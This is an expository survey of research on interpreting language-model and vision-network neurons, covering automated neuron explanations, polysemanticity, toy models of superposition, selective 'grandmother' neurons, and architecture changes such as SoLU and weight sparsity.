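Huang and colleagues tested neurons' causal effect by transplanting activations between prompts. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The tasks included converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. They replaced the activations of groups of neurons of different sizes, starting with the neurons that scored highest for a relevant explanation.

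On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer no more often than changing random neurons did, though neurons for numbers did somewhat better. The researchers got much larger effects when they instead chose neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure (1,280 neurons) accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers found no task on which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer as predicted.

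This differs greatly from the LSTM, where removing one neuron ruined verb agreement with plural subjects. But the test could easily miss small effects because it counts only whether the answer changes. For example, it would miss a neuron that makes 2001 only slightly more likely.

### Better descriptions of a newer model

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce repeated the exercise on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 458,752 MLP neurons. These neurons can have strong negative as well as positive activations, so the researchers wrote separate descriptions for each. For example, one neuron activated positively on mentions of the east coast of the United States and negatively on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest.

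They also had the explainer write 25 descriptions for each end of each neuron's activation range and kept the one with the best score. This made a large difference for some neurons. For one neuron in the last layer, five of the descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The one that scored 0.86 was about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and the others were about technical terms or questions about quality.

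For 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's descriptions scored 0.55. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could use the score to revise them, but the program had more attempts. Scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, whereas in GPT-2 they declined steadily.

The scores of 0.61 for Llama's neurons and 0.151 for GPT-2's don't show that Llama's are four times easier to explain, because Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. When they scored the same descriptions with an ordinary Llama model, the average fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. They also tested each description mainly on the texts that activated its neuron most, and they found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

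Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let a neuron have more than one description. Their system uses several language-model agents, one of which lists every plausible reason for a neuron's top activations, while another splits these reasons into single conditions. The system then groups similar conditions, so that each group stands for one meaning, and revises each group's description about five times, using the score as feedback. The table gives the range across the four layers they tested in each model.

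| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

These counts are close to the 3.6 patterns that people found in Geva and colleagues' model, but they depend just as much on the method. The first agent keeps every plausible reason, which tends to raise the counts, and the number of groups depends on how similar two conditions must be to count as one. The system might therefore count one broad meaning as several. The difference between Llama and the other models is less likely to come from the method, because the researchers used the same one on all three.

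### Complicated neurons or weak descriptions?

A low score can mean that a neuron is polysemantic, so that no short description fits it. It can also mean that the explainer wrote a bad description of a simple neuron, or that the simulator misapplied a good one.

Weak explainers and simulators clearly account for part of the problem. The "ab" neuron would have seemed impossible to explain if Choi and colleagues had stopped after one unlucky attempt. NeuronScope's revisions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10 without changing the number of meanings, so that much of the shortfall came from the earlier wording. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes that GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons were often too broad, and Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of them. An explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether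 the neuron should respond to pasta.

The simulator matters at least as much, since changing it lowered the average score for the same Llama descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that a high score might reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than a good description. They list ten studies that score descriptions by simulation and only three that test them by changing the model's activations, and they call for more causal tests.

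The best evidence that the neurons themselves are a problem comes from an experiment in which Bills and colleagues kept GPT-4 in both roles but stopped using single neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, had GPT-4 explain it, and adjusted the direction so that its values better matched the simulated ones. They repeated these steps several times. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. GPT-4 could therefore explain and simulate something in the layer well. The comparison flatters the directions, because the researchers adjusted them to fit their explanations, and it doesn't show that the model uses them. (Sparse autoencoders, a later section's subject, look for directions without this adjustment.)

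Human explanations of GPT-2's neurons scored higher than GPT-4's but still scored low, so a better explainer alone would probably not have been enough to produce high scores. Bills and colleagues found neurons that responded to "five or six different things with no discernible pattern", as quoted in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). These results suggest that polysemanticity is a large part of the reason for the low scores. According to OpenAI's summary, some neurons may represent a single concept that people have no word for, and a low score doesn't distinguish these neurons from polysemantic ones.

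Some neurons may also look polysemantic only because words have several meanings. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" in every sense would be active in texts about rivers and texts about money, so counting the topics of its top examples would overstate how many things it responds to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested whether neurons distinguish between a word's senses. In the 12-layer models it examined, which include GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons in any layer did so, and a looser threshold raised this to just under 2%.

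## Why would a network put several concepts on one neuron?

The leading explanation is that sharing neurons lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, with little interference when the features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. Neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons, and it is still unclear how much each reason contributes in large language models.

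### More features than neurons

Nobody has a full list of the features that a real network represents, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Each input x was a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature's number was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a smaller number of hidden neurons, h = Wx, and then reconstruct it:

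x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, the values that the neurons take when only that feature is on. The network reads a feature back by measuring how far h points along the same direction, so two features interfere if their directions overlap. The constants b shift each readout up or down, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training minimised the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each multiplied by the feature's importance, which represents how much it matters to the network's task.

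In one experiment, a network with five neurons had 20 features to represent, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without a ReLU, it always represented the five most important features and ignored the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As features became active less often, it began to represent more than five by giving them overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

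The simplest case of sharing is two features on one neuron, with W = [1, −1]. Feature A sets the neuron to 1 and feature B sets it to −1. The readouts are ReLU(h) for A and ReLU(−h) for B, and both are correct unless the two features are active together and cancel out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that as the two features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

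Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of the second feature. The best solution switched abruptly between leaving it out, giving it the whole neuron, and having both features share the neuron.

### Five features on two neurons

When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two neurons and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The table shows the two neurons' activations when a single feature is on, if each direction has length 1.

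| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| B | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| C | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| D | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| E | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 responds most to A, more weakly to B and E, and negatively to C and D. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would call it an A neuron. If neuron 1's activation is 0.309, either B or E could have caused it, and only neuron 2's activation distinguishes the two.

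Suppose only A is active. Before the constants are added, the readouts are 1 for A, 0.309 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.809 for C and D. If the constant b is −0.309 for every feature, B and E drop to zero, the ReLU sets C and D to zero, and A reads out as 0.691. Trained networks make up for this loss by lengthening the directions. With a length of about 1.2 and b at −0.447, A reads out as 1 and the others as 0. A feature at half strength still reads out too low, at 0.28 instead of 0.5.

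In the version with length 1, suppose A and C are both active. They are 144 degrees apart, so each gets a readout of 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, and the constant pushes both below zero. B lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, which leaves 0.309 after the constant is applied. The output is therefore missing both active features and includes one that isn't active. If A and B are active instead, they reinforce each other, and both read out correctly as 1. The harm from an overlap therefore depends on which features tend to occur together. In the toy networks, features that often occurred together ended up perpendicular where there was room and pointed in similar directions where there wasn't, while features that never occurred together often pointed in opposite directions.

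If each feature is active 1% of the time, only 2% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. The next table compares three ways of using the two neurons: one feature on each, two opposite pairs (four features), and the pentagon with lengthened directions. It shows the total squared error averaged over all inputs, assuming that active features always have the value 1 and that the network outputs the average value of any feature it ignores.

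| Chance that each feature is active | Non-empty inputs with two or more active | One feature per neuron | Two opposite pairs | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.143 | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 39% | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.381 |
| 40% | 72% | 0.720 | 0.880 | 1.114 |

When a network has two neurons for five features, a pentagon is by far the best arrangement if the features are rare. If each feature is active 20% of the time, opposite pairs work best, and at 40% it is better to give two features a neuron each and ignore the other three.

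The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large layer has far more of them than two neurons do, but a network can't use them all. Elhage and colleagues derived a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. For a given rarity, the number of features a network can recover grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The rarer the features are, the more it can recover per neuron.

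Many features of text are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for such a person would be inactive almost all the time, so this theory predicts few grandmother neurons for people in language models.

### Why features line up with neurons at all

Rotating the pentagon by any angle doesn't change the readouts, because they depend only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them. It does change what each neuron responds to, so asking what neuron 1 stands for means little in this network. Elhage and colleagues say a layer has a privileged basis if something in its design makes individual neurons different from other directions, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for such layers.

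Features most often line up with single neurons because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. If two features lie on two neurons, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a ReLU on each neuron leaves both intact. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These are still perpendicular, but the ReLU changes the second to (0, 0.71), which reads out as 0.5 for both features instead of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Training reduces such errors, so it tends to move features towards single neurons.

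A transformer applies an activation function to each MLP neuron separately, but not to the list of numbers it keeps for each token. This may be why individual positions in that list looked so hard to interpret in CLIP. Elhage and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the energy needed for firing plays a similar role in brains and favours sparse codes.

"Toy Models of Superposition" tests the effect of an activation function by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons. With the ReLU, many neurons represented exactly one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented two features, and then several. A weakness of the test is that the added ReLU doesn't help the network do its task, so training will remove the ReLU's effect if possible, for example by learning constants that keep every neuron positive.

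*Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, but the network had 100 features and only 40 neurons. When features were common, each neuron served a single feature. When they were rare enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons, so features can share neurons for computation as well as storage.

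When features were moderately rare, the most important ones tended to have neurons to themselves, while other neurons in the same network were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture. The same pattern made top examples so misleading in GPT-2 and BERT, although results from an invented task can't show that it has the same cause in those models.

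Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the basic results, though Redwood found that the boundaries between the different solutions moved a lot when it changed the activation function. Redwood's *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) used a different toy model and agreed with the main qualitative findings. The mechanism is therefore well established in toy networks. In real networks, the most direct support so far is the group of early-layer neurons that identified "social security" only in combination.

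### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, although people often use the words interchangeably. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to more than one feature. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is one possible explanation. If a layer is in superposition, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that has enough neurons for all its features.

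Shi and colleagues make the difference explicit by defining superposition by the directions of features, not by neurons. Without the ReLU, the two features turned by 45 degrees each activate both neurons, but their directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. The right rotation would separate them, but no rotation can give five features an axis each in a two-neuron layer.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example where the task itself favours mixed neurons. To multiply two numbers, a network with one hidden layer can use

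xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Some of those neurons respond when either x or y is large, so they look polysemantic to anyone who tests the two numbers separately. But there are only two features, and x + y and x − y may simply be the ones that the network uses. The essay offers no example of this from a real language model and attributes a substantial part of polysemanticity there to superposition. It also doubts that the multiplication example can explain neurons that respond to obviously unrelated things.

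Chance is another possible cause. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Lecomte and colleagues showed with theory and experiments that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. A network starts training with random weights, so some neurons happen to respond slightly to two features at once, and training can strengthen both connections. Suppose 100 features each start out most strongly connected to one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will. If the two features in a pair never occur together, sharing may not hurt performance, so training does little to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues found that regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) and noise in the neurons can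 both produce this outcome.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the hypothesis that dropout, a form of noise that randomly switches off some neurons at each training step, leads a network to store features redundantly. Each neuron would then carry parts of several features.

If networks have polysemantic neurons because they have too few neurons, getting rid of them means adding neurons or giving up features, but if the cause is chance, a better starting point for training might remove them without either. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report a way to initialize and train toy networks that makes them monosemantic, in some cases apparently without making them perform worse. The next section covers tests on full-sized language models with changed architectures, which are better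 evidence of whether this result holds beyond toy networks.

### The superposition catastrophe

Jeffrey Bowers, a defender of grandmother cells, used the word "superposition" in an argument for selective neurons eight years before *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens when a network has to keep several things active at once. If each thing is a pattern over several neurons, the sum of the patterns can be ambiguous, as it was when Ada and Cleo together looked the same as Ben and Dan. Neuroscientists call this the superposition catastrophe. The remedy is a localist code, and the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014) gives the example of separate neurons for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY.

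Bowers and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 200 hidden neurons to read a list of three-letter words and then report the words on it. The lists had one, three, five or seven words, from a vocabulary of 30 or 300. They called a neuron localist if there was a gap of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, between its activations for all words with some property and its activations for all other words. A neuron for the letter "n", for example, had to respond more to every word containing "n" than to any word without it. This test is far stricter than any passed by a neuron in the image network AlexNet.

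With the small vocabulary, lists of seven and the input format that made words most alike, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a neuron of their own. With 300 words there were more words than neurons, and networks trained on lists developed neurons for letters instead. They had an average of six letter neurons with lists of three and 28 with lists of five or seven, while networks that saw one word at a time had none. The networks trained on 300 words got only about 20% of seven-word lists right.

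A follow-up by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), trained networks to repeat lists in order. Selective neurons now appeared only when the lists came from the large vocabulary. One network had 33 of them by a looser threshold of 0.1, covering 23 of the 30 letters. It could also repeat words it had never seen in training, which the small-vocabulary network could not do in lists.

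The researchers then removed the selective neurons one at a time. On average, the network failed on about 25% of the words that contained the neuron's letter, and on almost none of the others. Here too, a neuron's selectivity had little to do with the effect of removing it. Two neurons responded to the letter "i". Removing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i", while removing the one with a selectivity of 0.99 did no harm. The less selective neuron may have made up for the loss of the other, but removing the only neuron for "x", which had a selectivity of 0.86, also did no harm.

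### An attempt to repeat the result

In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Bowers's university, Martin (2021) tried and failed to reproduce the 2014 findings. Networks with the original settings did not learn the hardest lists, so Martin changed the training method. None of the trained networks had a neuron that reached the 0.5 threshold, and longer lists did not produce more selective neurons.

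The most informative test used LSTMs instead of simple recurrent networks. The LSTMs got 98% of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary completely right, with no neuron selective for a word or a letter. A network can therefore avoid the catastrophe with a distributed code.

Martin also found that untrained networks were about as selective as trained networks with the same kind of starting weights. The most selective neuron in any of the experiments, at 0.498, was in an untrained network whose starting weights came from the wide range that Bowers and colleagues had used. Large random weights could therefore explain some selective neurons, but they can't easily explain why the number of letter neurons originally rose from none to 28 as the lists grew. With a 300-word vocabulary, a perfect letter neuron would practically never arise by chance.

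The thesis shows that the 2014 results depend on details of the network and its training, which is a serious problem for a theory about brains in general. It doesn't show that those results were wrong, because the training methods differed. Bowers's hypothesis may still explain why selective neurons develop, but the claim that networks need them to remember several things at once can no longer be defended.

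### Do the two theories conflict?

Bowers and colleagues argue that superposition pushes networks towards one neuron per concept, while Elhage and colleagues use it to explain why neurons respond to several. Much of this conflict arises because the two groups define superposition differently. Bowers uses the word for several things being active at the same moment, whereas Elhage and colleagues use it for storing many features in overlapping directions, whether or not those features are active. Elhage and colleagues would describe what Bowers calls a catastrophe as severe interference.

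Both theories predict that overlap does more harm when features occur together more often. Elhage and colleagues note that a network that represents only one item at a time can tolerate extreme superposition, which fits the distributed codes that Bowers found in networks trained on single words. The catastrophe also happens in the pentagon, where B appears in place of A and C when those two are active together, but it is rare enough to be worth accepting when each feature is active 1% of the time.

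This could also explain why the 2014 networks had letter neurons but no word neurons with the large vocabulary. Each word appears in about 2% of seven-word lists drawn from 300 words, while each letter appears in about half of them. If these networks behave like the toy models, the common letters should be the first to get their own neurons. The match is only suggestive, because 30 letters would fit into 200 neurons without any overlap.

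The theories still differ on how a network should represent many rare things at once, as a language model presumably does at every token. Layer size matters a great deal here. If features have random directions of length 1 and k other features are active at full strength in a layer of m neurons, the typical interference in any one readout is about √(k/m). With 64 active features in a layer of 6,400 neurons, the size of the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, that is 0.1, which a small negative constant could mostly remove. In a layer of 200 neurons, like those in Bowers's networks, it would be 0.57, more than half the strength of a real feature. A large language model can therefore keep many concepts active in overlapping directions, while the same number would overwhelm a small network.

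## Why do single-concept neurons seem rarer in language models than in vision models?

Single-concept neurons seem rarer in language models partly because researchers have tested the two kinds of model differently. When they judge both by the inputs that activate a neuron most, the gap is about two to one, much smaller than the best-known figures suggest. Nobody has isolated the cause of the remaining gap. The vision networks known for their object neurons differ from language models in many ways besides working with images, and researchers have tested few of these differences one at a time.

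| Difference | Well-known vision networks | Language models | Has anyone changed only this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer | 6,400 in each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL | Roughly, with little effect |
| Activation function | Usually ReLU | Often GELU, a smoother curve | Yes, but no known test of ReLU against GELU |
| Residual connections | None in AlexNet, VGG-16 or GoogLeNet | In every layer | No known test |
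| Concepts needed | Often 1,000 kinds of object or 365 kinds of scene | Anything people write about | Only in toy networks |
| Training goal | Usually to predict labels | To predict the next token | Not separately from the training data |
| What counts as a neuron | A filter, combined over the whole picture | One neuron, with an activation at each token | No known test |
| How people judge neurons | By looking at pictures | By reading passages, or by scoring GPT-4's explanations | No known test |

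A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can pass through the layer unchanged. The table also leaves out a difference in how neurons were selected. The famous vision neurons are ones that somebody noticed, while most figures for language models come from random samples or from every neuron in a model.

### Judging pictures and judging text

OpenAI's researchers judged 76% of a sample of CLIP's neurons interpretable, but only about 0.3% of GPT-2 XL's neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The CLIP figure is based mainly on the inputs that activated each neuron most. The GPT-2 score measures how well an explanation can be used to predict a neuron's activation at every token, which is a much harder test.

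*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports a test closer to the CLIP test. The team randomly selected 60 neurons from each of five ordinary transformers of different sizes. Members of the team spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. About 35% of the neurons met this standard.

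That is still less than half of the CLIP figure, but the evaluator's strictness can matter as much as the type of model. One evaluator accepted about 20% of these neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%.

Text also takes longer to judge than images. Someone can see at a glance that nine photographs all show dogs, but has to read passages one by one, and the feature they share may be subtle. For example, Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to numbers only when they count people. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a neuron that responds to numbers in general, or find no pattern at all.

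Quick judgements of pictures can be wrong too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe features from six vision transformers and rate their confidence. These features were directions that sparse autoencoders found, not single neurons. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. But their descriptions agreed with each other least for those features, and people were worst at pointing to where the features would respond in a new picture.

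### Bigger networks

A bigger network has room to give more concepts their own neurons, so its neurons might be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They sampled 767 neurons and gave about 30 people per neuron the two-choice test used earlier to compare optimised images with photographs. People saw the photographs that activated a neuron most and least, and guessing would score 50%.

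People were right about 80% of the time, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored below GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't clearly raise scores either.

A score of 80% doesn't mean 80% of neurons track one concept. If the photographs for GoogLeNet's cat-and-car neuron included both cats and cars, people could easily match a new photograph of a cat to them. The new photographs were also the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with photographs from the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations, and accuracy dropped sharply. When they replaced the example photographs with images optimised to activate the neuron, accuracy fell close to chance.

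Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the test. They replaced the most activating photographs with ones from the middle of each neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the neuron responds to. People should then have done no better than guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the photograph that looked more like the least activating ones. In the original study the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, so the vision transformer scored further above its baseline, and the evidence that newer designs are harder to interpret is weak. The evidence against a large benefit from scale holds up better, although the control covered only two of the nine models.

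A much larger study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaced the people with a program that compares how similar the images look, and scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 vision models. The program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's and predicted which untested neurons people would find easiest and hardest. Models that classified images more accurately had less interpretable neurons on average. But the program does the same two-choice task, so it may have the same flaw.

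Size made little difference in language models too. In Elhage and colleagues' ordinary transformers, about a third of neurons passed both in a one-layer model and in a 64-layer model with about 50 billion adjustable numbers. Size alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between vision and language. It could still have a more complicated effect, because a larger model probably also represents more concepts, which could use up the extra capacity.

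### Mixed neurons in images, brains and tables

If something about language caused polysemantic neurons, vision networks should mostly be free of them. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested whether directions in a vision network are easier to interpret than its neurons. They took an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, grouped the pictures by the activations they caused, and used each group to define a direction. For each neuron and direction, they measured how similar its five most activating pictures were to one another.

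The directions scored higher than the neurons. Adding two neurons together usually made the result harder to interpret, but a good fraction of pairs were clearer than either neuron alone. The neurons that were already clearest had the least room for improvement.

Klindt and colleagues found a similar advantage for directions in recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. In one dataset, which contained the responses of 449 recording sites to 1,379 pictures, they found directions for faces, keyboard keys and round objects, among others. This suggests that single cells in the monkey brain also mix features that combinations of cells separate.

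There are two reasons for caution. The researchers found the same kind of gap in untrained networks, so part of the advantage must come from the method or the pictures rather than from learning. Their measure also agreed with people's judgements mainly in early layers, so they studied an early layer, and early layers contain few neurons for whole objects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested directions with people. In experiments with 481 participants, directions were easier to interpret than neurons in both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. They also measured how closely each direction lined up with a single neuron:

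alignment = (√p − Σ|dᵢ| / √Σdᵢ²) / (√p − 1),

where p is the number of neurons in the layer and the d's are the weights that the direction gives them. With four neurons, a direction that uses only one scores 1, one that uses two equally scores 0.59, and one that uses all four equally scores 0.

The ResNet-50's directions aligned less well with neurons than the VGG-16's did. People found the two networks similarly easy to interpret when judging neurons, but found the ResNet-50 easier when judging directions. In the same way, a language model might have features as clear as a vision network's but spread them over more neurons, so counting concept neurons would make the language model look harder to interpret than it is.

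A network that works with neither images nor text also had few selective neurons. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, examined TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it emergency-department records for four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would be admitted to hospital, and used diagnosis codes as the concepts. For each neuron and concept they calculated

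surprisal = −ln(share of neurons at least as informative about the concept)

selectivity = surprisal for the concept / total surprisal over all concepts.

A neuron that was informative about only one concept would have a selectivity of 1. Most neurons were not selective, and the highest value was 0.73, for a neuron related to congenital malformations. That neuron was fairly selective, but its surprisal of 6.13 means that four of the other 2,303 neurons were at least as informative about the same diagnosis. The best candidates were statistically significant for two of the four tasks, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had not found a grandmother cell.

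This result makes it less likely that language is the only cause. It doesn't show whether single-concept neurons are more common in models trained on tables than in those trained on images or text, because nobody has applied the same measure to all three. The "neurons" were also entries in the vectors passed between TabPFN's layers, not MLP neurons.

### Changing the activation function

The best controlled experiment on language models changed how neurons compute their activations. Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

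SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x is the list of values in a layer and softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. If one neuron has the value 4 and three others have 0, the activations hardly change. If all four have the value 1, each falls to ¼. The function therefore favours features that sit on one neuron over features spread across several.

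On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step that rescales the activations after SoLU. The evaluators then judged neurons from these models and from the ordinary ones without knowing which type of model each neuron came from.

| Model | Ordinary transformer | With SoLU and normalisation |
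|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% interpretable | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in models of up to 40 layers is unlikely to be chance, because it appeared at four sizes. In the 64-layer model, the nine-point difference between two samples of 60 neurons could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

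The new models used both SoLU and an added normalisation step, so the researchers also trained a 16-layer model with only the normalisation. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and new models, so SoLU may account for only about half of the gain.

The extra normalisation step also seems to have let the models keep some features spread over many neurons. SoLU shrinks such features, but the normalisation can enlarge them again when no single neuron is strongly active. One researcher examined a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the normalisation than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but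 the result is consistent with the shared features having moved into weak activations.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their test because it covers only a neuron's strongest activations. This problem is worse for designs like SoLU, which make strong activations cleaner. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that an activation function can change what a neuron's top examples look like, but weaker evidence that it makes neurons monosemantic.

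The SoLU models contained neurons for famous people and geographic regions, much like CLIP's. Earlier searches of language models had not found neurons for particular people, so a model's design may affect which concepts have their own neurons. But Elhage and colleagues examined most of these neurons only briefly and did not measure their recall or precision.

None of this explains why the vision networks had clearer neurons, because those networks used ReLU, not SoLU. To test whether the usual activation functions explain the gap, researchers would have to compare ReLU and GELU in otherwise identical models.

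### Removing most of the connections

Limiting how many connections each neuron has is another way to discourage a network from sharing neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Spreading one concept over many neurons uses too many of these scarce connections.

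They then looked for the smallest part of each model (a circuit) that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation and checked that the model could still do the task. On average, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

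The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron was active for any opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head carried the type of mark forward to the end of the text. When the researchers removed just the parts in a circuit, the model became much worse at the task. Tests based on top examples don't provide this kind of causal evidence.

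Even so, some neurons were still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, and only some parts of the quotation circuit responded to a single thing across all the training text. Gao and colleagues also did not report the share of concept neurons, and smaller circuits do not show that it increased. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights had a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models, but this result concerns weights, not neurons.

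Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. When the researchers kept the total number of weights the same and set more of them to zero, circuits became smaller but the models became worse at predicting code.

Like the SoLU experiment, this one shows that a language model's internal structure depends partly on its designers' choices. It doesn't explain the gap either, since the vision networks were not trained to keep most of their weights at zero.

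### Labels, residual connections and the number of concepts

The evidence on training goals comes from vision networks, which tended to develop few object detectors when trained without human labels. Colin and colleagues' 2026 study found a similar pattern when it asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new picture. People scored 86 for a vision transformer trained on labels and between 71 and 80 for four of the same size trained without fixed labels, including CLIP (50 is chance).

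Labels may therefore encourage features that people find easy to name, and language models have no such labels. But the four models also learned from different pictures, and all the test pictures came from ImageNet, the dataset whose labels the first model learned to predict. The study also examined directions rather than single neurons, so it can't show whether labels make features more likely to line up with neurons.

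The evidence that residual connections explain the difference is even weaker. ResNet-50 has them and VGG-16 doesn't, which fits the finding that ResNet-50's directions line up less well with neurons. But ResNet-50 is also much deeper and uses batch normalisation, which reduced the number of concept detectors when researchers added it to AlexNet.

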